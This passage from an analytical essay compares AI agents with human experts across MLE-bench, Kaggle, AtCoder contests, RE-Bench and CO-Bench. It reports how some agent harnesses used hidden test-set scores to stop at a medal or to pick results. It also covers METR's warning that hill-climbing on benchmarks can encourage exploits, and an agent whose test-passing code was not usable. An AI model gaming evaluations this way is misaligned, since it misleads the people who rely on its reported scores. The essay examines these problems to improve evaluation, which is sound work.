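| KAPSO | 50.67% | stopped the run at a medal | main |

The charge against KAPSO, which the company Leeroo developed, is the easiest to accept. According to the complaint, KAPSO's developers openly described the stopping rule in their paper. The complaint treats using a medal flag as fundamentally different from hill-climbing on the score, but Toledo and colleagues' agents gained a lot even when test scores did not guide the search.

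The charge against Famou-Agent is less certain. Its team stated that the agent's feedback came only from a separate validation set. The complainant answered that the only MLE-bench scorer in the published code's history used the test set, and that the team had emptied the repository on 15 March, after other users had raised concerns. However, BenMyoung noted that the linked material belonged to the first version of the agent. So the code is good evidence about the entry that scored 43.56 per cent, but much weaker evidence about the two entries from version 2.0, including the one that led the main list at 64.44 per cent. Machine Heart reports that version 2.0 used no private feedback, but gives no evidence.

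The complainant argued more broadly that separate lists penalize teams for being honest. Of the 28 entries on the main list, they counted 15 with complete code, eight with partial material and five with nothing. A team that revealed nothing was treated as compliant, while a team that described its use of test scores could lose its place. The complainant wanted to return to a single list, with the use of test feedback stated beside each score. The incentive problem is real, but a single list would still rank medals earned with the private scores alongside medals earned without them.

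The complainant also argued that other differences might matter more than test feedback, since entries ran for between 12 and 36 hours and some had up to seven times the computing power of others. Nobody could conclude that test feedback had the larger effect, the complainant said, without experiments. Toledo and colleagues had already measured the effect of test scores, though with 2025 agents. Comparing leaderboard entries cannot show which effect is larger. MLEvolve, which the complainant classed as free of test feedback, earned 61.33 per cent in 12 hours, almost as much as LoongFlow in 24, but the two used different models and hardware.

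Compliance can be hard to check even when a team answers questions, as it was with Cobra Agent's entry. A commenter, snl3576, found that the entry's checking tool called the full grading command instead of the official checker. BenMyoung replied that the tool discarded the score and told the agent only whether the file was valid. The agent had called the tool 20 times or more in some runs and five times or fewer in others. The published wrapper code fits this account, but part of the software behind it is secret, so outsiders cannot confirm that no score reached the agent.

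The maintainers paused new submissions on 24 April 2026. Their form for new entries now includes a declaration that the harness shows the agent no signals derived from the test set during a run. The maintainers thus agree with AtrixTang in principle, and they no longer treat silence as compliance. But they still cannot check the declaration when the code is secret. On a narrow reading, the wording also permits a harness that ends the run once the agent's score would earn a medal, because the agent never sees the signal.

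One team signed the declaration while the pause was still in force. In May, *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026) reported medals in 20 of the 22 easiest contests, the same rate as Disarray's on that group, with programs chosen only by validation scores. If this is accurate, an agent can reach that level without test feedback. However, the result comes from a single run, and the list of contests differs from the official one. It includes a gold medal in the Spaceship Titanic contest and leaves out a contest on taxi fares, where the grading program awarded no medal. The developers blame a fault in the grader. On the official list, the result would be 19 out of 22, or 86 per cent.

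The maintainers planned to repair the faulty tasks, archive the old leaderboard and start a new one with a second version of the benchmark. Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues still cited their agent's top-three place on the old leaderboard in their ICML 2026 slides for *MARS*. *Praxist* (2026), which tests another agent on all 75 contests, reports only runs on its developers' own hardware. The developers did not compare these runs with the public leaderboard because its entries follow different conventions.

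### Sending agents' predictions to Kaggle

Some old Kaggle contests still accept late submissions, so researchers can score an agent on the original private test set. Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues (2025), in *KompeteAI*, did this for 15 of the easiest MLE-bench contests, chosen because their datasets were small. They ran six combinations of harness and model once each, and compared the medals on MLE-bench's test sets with those on Kaggle. They report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of medals:

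| Harness and model | Medals on MLE-bench | Medals on Kaggle | Contests with a medal on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 3 (20%) | 1 (7%) | 0 |
| RD-Agent, o1-preview | 4 (27%) | 2 (13%) | 1 |
| AIDE, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 (13%) | 1 (7%) | 0 |
| RD-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 (13%) | 1 (7%) | 0 |
| ML-Master, DeepSeek-R1 | 4 (27%) | 2 (13%) | 1 |
| MLE-STAR, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 (20%) | 2 (13%) | 1 |
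| Total | 18 | 9 | 3 |

The agents earned twice as many medals on MLE-bench as on Kaggle. Kulibaba and colleagues attribute the difference to MLE-bench's new test sets, which come from Kaggle's training data and may be easier to predict than Kaggle's own test sets. For example, in a speech-recognition contest outside the 15, the benchmark has a known fault: the same speakers can appear in both the new training set and the new test set, so a model can do well by learning their voices.

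The last column suggests that chance also played a large part. Six of the nine Kaggle medals came in contests where the same agent had none on MLE-bench. If the new test sets were simply easier, the agents should have earned medals there too. Across the 90 pairs of agent and contest, 15 had a medal only on MLE-bench and six only on Kaggle. Even if the pairs were independent, which they are not, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The direction of the gap is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

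Feedback is an unlikely cause of this gap. The complainant in issue 138 found no sign of test feedback in any of the four harnesses, so the harnesses probably had no such feedback to lose on Kaggle. The experiment did not vary access to scores, so it cannot show how much LoongFlow or KAPSO gained from their access. It does show that MLE-bench medals can overstate an agent's standing among Kaggle contestants even when the agent never sees a test score. To learn how much Kaggle's own feedback helps, researchers would have to run the same agent in live contests with and without the five public scores a day.

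Kulibaba and colleagues also entered agents in 11 contests from 2024 and 2025, whose contestants had used nearly the same tools as the agents. No agent earned a medal. Their system, KompeteAI, beat 14 per cent of contestants, but 47.6 per cent in the 15 older contests. Both figures come from Kaggle's test sets, so the new splits cannot explain the drop. Newer tools and familiarity with old solutions may have helped the agent in the older contests, but the recent ones may also have been harder. The agents used models from 2025 and had six hours per contest, so today's agents would probably do better.

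KompeteAI also did better against Kaggle contestants when it could judge its ideas faster, even though the scores that guided it were its own estimates. It trains some models only briefly and has a language model predict their final scores. Without these predictions, it completed about four rounds of search in a fixed time instead of about 12, and the share of contestants it beat fell from 47.6 to 41.6 per cent in the older contests and from 14 to 7.4 per cent in the recent ones.

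## Putting agents under the rules of a programming contest

Researchers who compare agents with past Kaggle contestants depend on a limited amount of secret test data. AtCoder's heuristic contests are easier to reproduce because AtCoder gives contestants a program that generates as much test data as they want. AI companies have also entered agents in live contests, where people were solving the same new problem at the same time.

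### How a heuristic contest works

AtCoder holds 10 to 18 AtCoder Heuristic Contests (AHCs) a year, and each attracts about 1,000 people. Contestants all work on a single optimisation problem, with about four hours in a short contest and one to two weeks in a long one. In AHC006, for example, each contestant's program received 1,000 food orders, chose 50 of them and planned a route that collected each meal before delivering it. A route of length T earned 10⁸/(1000 + T) points, so shortening it from 5,000 to 4,900 raised the score by 1.7 per cent. The scorer added up the points from 100 secret inputs, and a program that failed on any of them got zero.

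The program had two seconds per input. Many contestants use such time for simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a solution and keeps the improvements. To help it escape local optima, it also accepts some changes that make the solution worse, but fewer as time runs out. Contestants are therefore searching for a program that itself searches for a good route.

Contestants can score a program on their own machines with AtCoder's input generator, and a visualiser shows them what the program does. The official inputs come from the same generator, so a contestant who doubts a small gain can test it on thousands of new inputs. This makes overfitting much easier to avoid than on Kaggle, but it doesn't limit the number of attempts.

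Contestants can also submit a program for an instant score on 50 to 300 hidden inputs. Long contests use new inputs for the final ranking, but in short ones the score on the hidden inputs is final. In AHC006, each contestant's best submission counted, which slightly rewarded luck. If the scores of ten equally good programs varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent, the best would score about 0.8 per cent above their average.

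### How ALE-Bench copies the contest

Imajuku and colleagues worked with AtCoder to build ALE-Bench from 40 past problems. When a run begins, the benchmark starts a timer. The agent can read the problem, score its program on 50 supplied inputs, generate more inputs and use the visualiser any number of times. It can then submit only one program. The benchmark runs this program on the original contest's secret inputs, using the same type of processor as AtCoder, and calculates where the program would have ranked.

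People and the agent can both score their solutions locally as often as they like. The official feedback favours people, because in a short contest they can submit repeatedly and keep their best result, while the agent gets a single try. People also see the live standings, and some can guess from other contestants' scores which approach is working. Imajuku and colleagues accept that this makes the contest slightly harder for the agent.

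Agents benefit from speed and from unlimited computing power. The benchmark's rules fix the hardware that runs the submitted program but not the hardware the agent uses to write it. ALE-Agent, the harness that Imajuku and colleagues built for these contests, asks a language model for 30 new versions of a promising program at once. Testing one version on 50 inputs takes about ten seconds, so four hours are enough for 1,440 tests even if they run one after another. Because scoring is this fast, agents can turn almost all of their advantage in thinking time into extra attempts. Sakana AI, the Japanese company behind ALE-Agent, says in its blog post *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* that a person revises their code at most a dozen times in a four-hour contest.

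However, a dozen revisions can involve far more than a dozen scorer queries. AtCoder lets contestants use tools such as Optuna, which automatically tries many settings for a program's parameters and scores each one. A person with such a tool may make hundreds of queries without changing the design of the program. The agent's main advantage is therefore that it can write and test more different programs.

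Agents might also have seen the old problems and their solutions in training. Imajuku and colleagues found no clear change in results around the dates when the models' training data ended. One of the contest organisers read the 12 best programs from the main experiment and found no sign of copying.

### Results from 2025

ALE-Bench turns each rank into a "performance", a number usually between 0 and 3,500. The human average is 1,260. In the first experiment, each of 22 models wrote one program per problem, with a few more tries if the program failed to run. The best model, OpenAI's o3-high, averaged 1,044.

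In the second experiment, models revised their programs for four hours and saw a local score after each version. GPT-4.1 mini rose from 769 to 1,217, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 832 to 1,352 and o4-mini-high from 841 to 1,520. The o4-mini-high result would rank in the top 22 per cent of contestants. The gains come from having more time to work as well as from seeing more scores.

A third experiment, on ten of the problems, better shows the effect of generating more programs. The numbers of model responses per problem in the table are estimates, calculated by dividing the cost per problem by the cost per response. Most responses contain one program.

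| Model and harness | Responses per problem | Performance, short contests | Performance, long contests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, simple loop | about 270 | 1,012 | 1,021 | 1,016 |
| o4-mini-high, simple loop | about 150 | 1,449 | 1,373 | 1,411 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, simple loop | about 70 | 1,160 | 1,237 | 1,198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ALE-Agent, one version at a time | about 80 | 1,448 | 1,079 | 1,264 |
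| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ALE-Agent, 30 versions at a time | about 890 | 2,285 | 1,474 | 1,879 |

Among the simple loops, the model with the most responses did worst, so a large number of attempts does not make up for a weak model. But with the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, going from 80 responses to 890 within the same four hours improved the result from the top 47 per cent of contestants to the top 7 per cent. The cost rose from $11 to $100 per problem. The extra attempts may not explain the whole gain, because the wider search also changed how the harness chose which programs to develop, and ten problems are a small sample.

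The gain was 837 points in short contests and 395 in long ones. This fits what Imajuku and colleagues suspect, that agents win short contests partly through volume. If a person makes a dozen revisions in four hours, the agent's 890 responses are 74 times as many. If the person keeps up that rate for 60 hours of a long contest, they make 180 revisions, and the agent's responses are only about five times as many. However, the long contests in this experiment originally lasted between 199 and 343 hours, while the agents had four hours for every problem, so their weaker results there may simply reflect a lack of time.

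Agents do not always use the scoring they are allowed. OpenHands, a general-purpose coding harness, had the same four hours and tools, but with o4-mini-high it averaged 859, compared with 1,411 for the simple loop. Its low costs suggest that it often stopped early.

### Average performance and rating

AtCoder also rates contestants by combining their performances across contests. In the four-hour experiment, o4-mini-high's rating would have put it in the top 11.8 per cent of active contestants, much higher than its average performance suggests.

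Imajuku and colleagues recommend the average because AtCoder designed the rating for people, who choose which contests to enter. Very good results raise the rating and bad ones barely lower it, so that people aren't afraid to compete or try a risky idea. This helps an agent whose results are uneven. o4-mini-high reached a performance of 2,400 on 5 per cent of the problems, about as often as people with the same rating (4 per cent), but it reached 1,600 on only 32.5 per cent, compared with 56.2 per cent for those people. The rating therefore works a little like a best-of-k score across contests, which makes an agent that enters all of them look better than it is.

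The benchmark of Imajuku and colleagues has since moved towards comparing models by the number of revisions they make, and its published results now cover 102 models at five revision budgets. At the smallest budget, according to Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2026), each model writes 15 programs and the one with the median local score counts, which removes the benefit of a lucky best attempt.

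### Agents in live contests

Live contests avoid the problem of old solutions in the training data. The table includes one event outside AtCoder, the web-service contest ISUCON.

| Contest | Time | AI entrant's place | Reported attempts | Reported cost | Terms of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHC046, spring 2025 | 4 hours | ALE-Agent, 154th (top 16%) | hundreds or thousands of programs | none | AtCoder's permission |
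| AHC047, May 2025 | 4 hours | ALE-Agent, 21st (top 2%) | hundreds or thousands of programs | none | AtCoder's permission |
| World Tour Finals 2025 | 10 hours | OpenAI, 2nd of 13 | none | none | exhibition match |
| AHC058, December 2025 | 4 hours | ALE-Agent, 1st, against 804 people | 4,773 model calls | about $1,300 | AtCoder's permission |
| World Tour Finals 2026 | 2 days | OpenAI, 1st, against the human finalists | none | none | exhibition match |
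| ISUCON 2026 | 8 hours | Claude Code in a contestant's harness, 1st | none | none | no limits on AI |

In AHC047, ALE-Agent climbed from 82nd to 21st place as it gave its simulated annealing a wider range of moves. But it sometimes failed to fix bugs, misjudged how long its programs would take to run, and kept refining parts of the code that contributed little to the score.

A month later, AtCoder restricted this way of working for everyone else. AtCoder's *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* (2025) described the new rule as a preventive measure that applied to every heuristic contest from AHC049 onward. Contestants could still ask a language model for ideas or code, but the full rules (AtCoder, 2025) prohibited using scripts to generate many candidate programs and then choosing among them by score. AtCoder's reasons were that this method was extremely strong in short contests, where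 people have little time for trial and error, and that it could make contests "pay-to-win".

ALE-Agent worked this way when it won AHC058 six months later. Sakana AI reports that the agent made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro, wrote programs in parallel, selected the best and used lessons from earlier attempts in later ones. It competed with special permission. Everyone had the same time limit, problem and scorer, but AtCoder had banned the human contestants from using the agent's main method.

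The problem in AHC058 was to plan 500 steps of investment in machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on. Small changes to a plan rarely lead from one overall strategy to a better one, so a simple search gets stuck. ALE-Agent escaped by rebuilding large parts of its plan at once. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models. The agent's simulated annealing surprised him, and he saw its huge number of attempts, combined with reasoning, as an advantage people do not have. But he thought people had analysed the problem more accurately.

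The contest also gives some evidence that the number of model calls doesn't fully explain the agent's win. The runner-up, yosupo, also escaped by changing large parts of the plan, and the agent and yosupo swapped the lead during the contest. So a person could find the central idea without thousands of model calls. Yoichi Iwata, who runs the heuristic contests, thought the agent had gained the edge by rebuilding plans in more varied ways. Sakana AI has not established which parts of the agent mattered most.

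One win is also weak evidence of consistency. After AHC058, ALE-Agent's record corresponded to a rating of 2,592, or 66th place among active contestants, even though ratings tend to overstate agents' ability.

### The World Tour Finals

AtCoder invites about a dozen of its best contestants to the World Tour Finals each year. In 2025, an OpenAI model competed in the heuristic final. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that it worked for ten hours without human help, under the same rules as the finalists. The model led for most of the contest, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it near the end. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) puts Dębiak's score at about 1.81 trillion points and the model's at about 1.65 trillion, a margin of 9.5 per cent.

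This result seemed to support the idea that agents have an early advantage and people catch up when they have more time. The conditions of the 2026 final seemed better for people, as it lasted two days and the organisers chose a problem they thought would suit them. The finalists were very strong, with ratings from 2,904 to 3,332 in AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026). Yet OpenAI's system won easily. Dębiak told Understanding AI that people would probably have needed at least a few more days to match its score, although he stressed that this was hard to predict.

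The rules of the 2026 final limited official feedback but not local scoring. AtCoder required a five-minute wait between submissions, accepted none between 22:00 and 08:00, and ranked each contestant's last valid program on new inputs. The overnight break may have added to the agent's advantage. Nine of the finalists told AtCoder that they usually sleep six to ten hours, so if OpenAI's system could keep running while submissions were closed, it had many more working hours than they did.

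OpenAI has not disclosed how many programs its system tried, so the score alone cannot show whether the result came from better ideas or more attempts. But a second contest that week suggests that the system did not need a score it could raise gradually. That contest, in the algorithm division, used pass/fail problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five problems, including two that no person solved, and scored 8,300 points, while the best person scored 4,300. Borys Minaiev, who works at OpenAI, described the system as a model with a small harness that lets it use more computation, without internet access. Two of the problems took it hours and several failed attempts, so repeated attempts still helped.

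### A rule that became hard to apply

By mid-2026, AtCoder's ban on automated trial and error no longer worked well. Contestants could still use ordinary chat services, but some of these had begun to write, test and improve a program by themselves after a single normal request. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) proposed allowing such services in long contests, because users cannot easily tell what a service does internally. AtCoder withdrew the proposal on 30 July and asked contestants for their views.

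For long contests, AtCoder's *Survey on Participation Divisions for Long-Term AHCs* (2026) proposed separate divisions for people who use generative AI and people who don't. The divisions would share the same problem and standings but have separate ratings. The proposal would ban purpose-built systems such as ALE-Agent from both, because AtCoder wants people to compete at solving problems, not at developing AI systems.

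Starting with AHC070 on 29 August 2026, AtCoder banned almost all generative AI from its short contests, except for translation and a few code-completion tools. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) explains that expensive subscriptions can give access to better models, longer reasoning and more trials. AtCoder is also considering an official AI service with a fixed credit limit. Contestants could use no other AI service, so everyone would have the same budget for AI help.

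ISUCON, by contrast, allowed everything. An engineer known as kawasy won in 2026 with a harness that ran Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code for eight hours without human intervention. But *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい* (laiso, 2026) argues that the preparation, which took more than three months, mattered most. During that time kawasy tested the harness on old ISUCON problems and on new ones made for the purpose. The harness also had a tool that set a target score based on past scores and the remaining time, and stopped when a run beat the target. If the same program's score varies between runs, such a tool can select for luck as well as speed.

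According to laiso, several of the decisive changes were fairly classic, such as replacing the database with data held in memory. A skilled team could have thought of them too. But whywaita and the other problem-setters expected contestants to use AI, so they had put more possible improvements into the task than in earlier years. A task with many separate improvements to find and test within eight hours suits a fast agent especially well.

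### What equal rules leave unequal

Agents can still make more attempts than people under the contest rules, because the rules hardly restrict attempts. The wait between submissions limits only how often an agent can get an official score, and ALE-Agent barely needed official scores in AHC058. It had already used local scoring to improve its program when it made its first submission, two hours into the contest, and it immediately took first place. A longer wait or fewer submissions would probably have changed little.

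A cap on submissions restricts participants more when they have only a rough scorer of their own, as o1-ioi did at the International Olympiad in Informatics. AtCoder's contestants have a nearly perfect local scorer from the start, so a cap restricts an agent much less there.

The copied rules do make the advantage measurable. They hold the problem, the hours and the scorer fixed, so researchers can vary the number of programs and see how far the agent's rank moves. In the ALE-Agent experiment, an elevenfold increase in responses moved the same model from the middle of the field to near the top. A report that gave only the better rank and the four-hour limit would have hidden that increase.

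Whether that advantage is unfair depends on what the contest is for. AtCoder wants to reward people's own reasoning and experiments, while a delivery company that needs short routes might pay $1,300 for the best program by the end of the afternoon. How much of ALE-Agent's win came from the number of attempts is a separate question. One way to find out would be to enter it twice in the same contest, once with its full search and once limited to a dozen revisions.

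## Hired experts with the same scorer and the same hours

Researchers who hire their own experts can set the conditions for both people and agents, whereas in a contest they fit the agent to rules the organisers wrote for people. They usually give both sides the same task, scorer and number of hours, and let both query the scorer as often as they like.

### Eight hours on RE-Bench

METR built RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks, for this kind of comparison and released it in November 2024. In one task, participants write low-level code that makes a graphics chip compute a given function as fast as possible. In another, they speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new data) without changing what the script produces. In others, they try to produce a model with a lower error, or one that beats a reference model more often.

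METR's Neev Parikh explained the design in The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a podcast interview recorded in December 2024. The experts came from METR's professional contacts, leading doctoral programmes and METR's hiring process. Most worked for about eight hours on a single task that matched their background. Agents had the same environment and rules, including internet access.

The designer of each task also wrote a reference solution, which took much longer than eight hours. For a task about running time, the score is roughly

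(T₀ − T)/(T₀ − R),

where T₀ is the running time at the start, T is the participant's and R is the reference solution's. If a script takes 40 minutes at the start and the reference solution takes 20, a participant who gets it down to 30 scores 0.5. Anyone who beats the reference scores more than 1. METR deliberately left some easy improvements in each task, so that even weak participants would make some progress. A participant who tests ideas quickly can collect these early points within minutes.

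According to Parikh, people made little progress in the first two hours because they were reading about the problem and getting oriented. Agents often wrote a solution in the first three minutes and improved their score within 15. Later on, people kept making progress, while agents tended to get stuck repeating their first approach. Over eight hours, the leading models of the time placed between the tenth and fortieth percentile of the experts. With a two-hour limit, the same agents would have done much better relative to the same people.

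Agents did better when METR ran several independent attempts and kept the best one, though still not as well as the top experts. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a 2026 post by two METR researchers, reports that METR expected these gains to level off as it added attempts, but the gains did not. Scores within a single long attempt usually did level off. The post points out that a harness can avoid this by running many short attempts in a row and keeping the highest score, because agents on RE-Bench can typically see their scores as they work.

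Eight hours are enough for 16 such half-hour attempts. If their scores were independent and normally distributed, the best would average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. An expert can't make independent attempts, because she remembers her earlier ones. Her memory usually helps her, but it also makes her more likely to repeat the same mistake in every attempt.

Newer agents have overtaken the average expert on these tasks. A run counts as a success if it reaches the pass mark set by Kwa and colleagues, which is the experts' average score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists success rates from METR's published run logs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, succeeded in 9 per cent of its runs, GPT-5.2 in 35 per cent, Claude Opus 4.5 in 62 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 in 97 per cent. These rates do not measure how far an agent exceeded the pass mark or how many tests it needed to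 reach it.

The best agents now also keep improving beyond the first few hours. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs by 18 models on a challenge to train a small language model more efficiently. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, had closed about 41 per cent of the gap to the human record after 24 hours and 81.7 per cent after 8.7 days. The time limit changes how the models rank. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro ranked third after 24 hours but seventh in the final results, partly because some rivals ran for longer.

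### Thirty minutes on CO-Bench

*CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used a much shorter limit. Its 36 problems include packing containers, scheduling aircraft landings and planning delivery routes. The score for each test case is the ratio between the participant's result and the best known one, so 1 means the two are equally good. A program that crashes or breaks a rule gets 0.

The human experts were the researchers themselves, who had published widely in related areas. They spent up to 30 minutes on each problem and could use a development set of practice cases and any tools, including AI. Agents had a limited number of steps in which to submit programs and receive scores on the same development set. The final scores came from separate test cases that the agents never saw, so fitting the practice cases too closely would not have helped them.

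The table shows how OpenAI's o3-mini did with different amounts of feedback.

| Participant | Average score | Problems on which it beat the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert, up to 30 minutes | 0.803 | – |
| o3-mini, one answer without scores | 0.571 | 6 of 36 |
| o3-mini, best of several independent answers | 0.774 | 15 of 36 |
| o3-mini, repeated revision of its best program | 0.840 | 25 of 36 |
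| o3-mini, evolutionary search | 0.842 | 23 of 36 |

Whether the model beat the expert depended on its access to the scorer. The model was far behind with a single answer, slightly behind when the scorer was used to pick its best answer, and ahead when it could also revise its programs. But many attempts did not make up for a weak model, as GPT-4o reached only 0.614 with the same repeated revision.

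The human baseline has some weaknesses. The experts had helped design the benchmark and knew the problems, which probably helped them, but half an hour is very little time to write and debug a good optimisation program. A longer limit might have changed the result, as it did on RE-Bench. The experts' programs were slightly more reliable, giving valid solutions to every test case on 22 problems, compared with 20 for the agent that revised its best program. A company that needs a valid schedule every morning might still prefer the experts' programs.

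### What to hold equal

Researchers could give people and agents the same hours, money, scorer queries, computing power or tools. The choice can greatly affect the comparison, as an invented example shows. The task is to speed up a program that takes 100 seconds. An engineer costs $100 an hour and makes six queries in that time, while an agent costs $5 an hour and makes 60. There is also a group of 20 copies of that agent, each on its own machine, and only the group's best result counts. The table gives the best running time, in seconds, that each participant has reached by the limit.

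| Limit | Engineer | One agent | 20 copies | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 30 | 40 | 27 | 20 copies |
| $40 | 100 | 40 | 55 | one agent |
| 48 queries | 30 | 62 | 100 | engineer |
| 8 machine-hours | 30 | 40 | 55 | engineer |
| 8 hours, and the engineer may use the agent | 25 | 40 | 27 | engineer |

The $40 budget pays for eight hours of one agent, but only 24 minutes of either the engineer or the 20 copies. After 24 minutes the engineer is still reading the code. The 48 queries last her the whole day, while one agent uses them up in 48 minutes and the 20 copies in less than three minutes. The first four rows describe the same work stopped at different points.

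The result also depends on the size of the limit. With $800 instead of $40, the engineer and the 20 copies could each work for eight hours, and the copies would win by three seconds.

METR gave people and agents equal time in RE-Bench mainly because it was simple. Parikh said that comparing them by cost would require varying spending on labour and computing separately, which is hard when each human result takes an expert a whole day.

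Giving people and agents equal hours doesn't settle how many people an agent should be compared with. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a METR colleague's suggestion that the calendar time a large team needs may be a better measure of a task's difficulty than the time one person needs. A team can divide up a month-long project, which it can't usefully do with a one-hour debugging job. By the same reasoning, a team of engineers would be a better match for the 20 copies than one engineer.

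Comparing agents and people on equal budgets accounts for the number of agent copies and the hours they run, which an equal-time comparison ignores. But the result then depends on wages, the price of using a model, and which expenses the researchers include. METR graphed RE-Bench results by cost but left out the cost of the graphics chips.

The machine-hours in the table cover only the machines that run the program, not the chips that run the language model. The engineer has no equivalent of those chips, so counting them would favour her even more.

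A rule that both sides may use the same tools becomes harder to interpret when one of the tools is an agent. If AI is banned for the human participants and the people who rely most on it stay away, those who remain may not represent skilled professionals in general. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more developers refused to join a METR study because they did not want to work without AI. Becker and colleagues also could not reliably measure how long a task took when developers ran several agents at once.

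When people can use AI, the result depends on which model they have, as in METR's pilot study with two models. The study counted only the time people were actively working, so eight recorded hours can span a longer period if an agent keeps working while the person is away.

### The case for and against equal queries

Giving the engineer and the agent the same number of scoring queries comes closest to measuring the quality of each attempt. If both have 48, neither can win by trying more often. When scores are estimates from a finite test set, an equal limit also gives both the same number of chances to get lucky and to learn about the test cases.

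But researchers cannot fairly impose such a limit after the fact. The agent in the table made its first 48 queries expecting to be able to make hundreds more. If it had known about the limit, it might have spent ten minutes on each attempt instead of one, and its result would probably have been better than 62 seconds. Likewise, an engineer who knew that the $40 budget gave her only 24 minutes would not spend all of them reading. A fair test needs new runs in which everyone knows the limit from the start.

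A limit set at the human rate also restricts only the AI agent, since the engineer wanted only 48 queries. A lower limit, such as ten, would force both to plan their queries. This would show who makes better use of scarce feedback, but that is a different skill from making a program fast in a day.

A limit on official queries has little effect when participants can score their own work, as in AtCoder's contests. To enforce a stricter limit, researchers would have to ban ordinary testing, such as timing one part of the program, and that ban would make the task unlike real programming.

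### Work without a fast score

A stronger objection to unlimited scoring is that much real research has no fast, clear score. A researcher who picks a new direction may not know for months whether the choice was good. If an agent beats experts mainly by testing many ideas against a scorer, its lead might disappear on research like this.

In November 2026, METR updated its measurements of time horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

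Kinniment and colleagues also added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff rated the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

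These results fit the objection, but they do not show that missing feedback was the cause. Designing a test and speeding up a script differ in many ways besides access to a scorer. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers would have to give agents the same design task twice, once with frequent ratings and once without. Faisal also notes that the judgement tasks are few and that most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

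The models are also improving at this work. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A lead on scored tasks does not automatically carry over to judgement, but agents can also improve at work where they have no scorer.

Data from AI companies suggest a similar gap in everyday work. Faisal describes an analysis by the investor Ramez Naam of figures published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In OpenAI's figures, models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on real tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. In Google's, the equivalent length was about nine minutes. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were about 11 hours and five hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. A missing scorer is only one possible reason for the gap. Real tasks may also come with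 vague instructions, or depend on knowledge that only a colleague has.

### Passing tests and producing usable work

Sometimes a fast score covers only part of what people want. In METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. METR compared the results of automatic tests that these developers had written with a full manual review of 15 of the agent's submissions.

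The agent passed all the tests in 38 per cent of its runs (95 per cent interval: ±19 points). None of the 15 reviewed submissions was ready to use. Four had passed all the automatic tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four.

The agent could not see the tests, so hill-climbing did not cause this gap. The score was incomplete whether or not the agent could query it. With unlimited queries, the agent would probably have passed more often, but the scores would have given it no reason to improve the documentation. METR warns that hill-climbing on such benchmarks may encourage exploits without making agents more useful.

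This is a good reason not to rely on the tests alone, but it is weaker evidence about how agents compare with people, because METR reviewed only the agent's submissions this way, not the developers' own work. In their post, joelbkr and a co-author mention that maintainers also reject a fair share of the changes people write. The two projects had unusually strict standards, the sample was small and the model is now old.

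Flawed work can also save time. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix a submission, including those that failed the tests, compared with 1.3 hours to do the original work. That would save about 36 minutes, minus the time needed to find the faults. METR calls its repair times very rough.

### Speed and low cost as abilities

The opposing view is that an agent's speed belongs in the comparison. Cotra describes agents as much cheaper and much more patient than people, and expects this to let them do far more documentation and project management than human teams ever do. Patience also helps in optimisation, because most people would not test the 300th small change to a program, even if it might be the one that works.

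If the score measures what the user wants, there is little reason to discount such a result. There is more reason to discount it when the score is only a stand-in for the real goal, because the agent then also gets faster at raising the score in ways that don't serve that goal.

Defenders of equal hours can add that people may automate their own search. RE-Bench gave experts the same environment as the agents, and CO-Bench let them use any software. An expert could write a script that tries a thousand settings unattended. If she chooses to test six ideas carefully instead, she may have good reasons.

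Allowing both experts and agents to use scripts does not give them the same ability to search. An ordinary search script only tries the options its author has thought of, while an agent can write a different algorithm for each attempt. An expert would need a language model to automate that step, and her result would then measure a person and an AI together.

The last argument is that equal hours may actually be unfair to the agent. joelbkr and the co-author want benchmarks to give agents "adequate" labour, which means letting them work until their results stop improving or until they have cost more than a person would. They describe three benchmarks where this did not happen:

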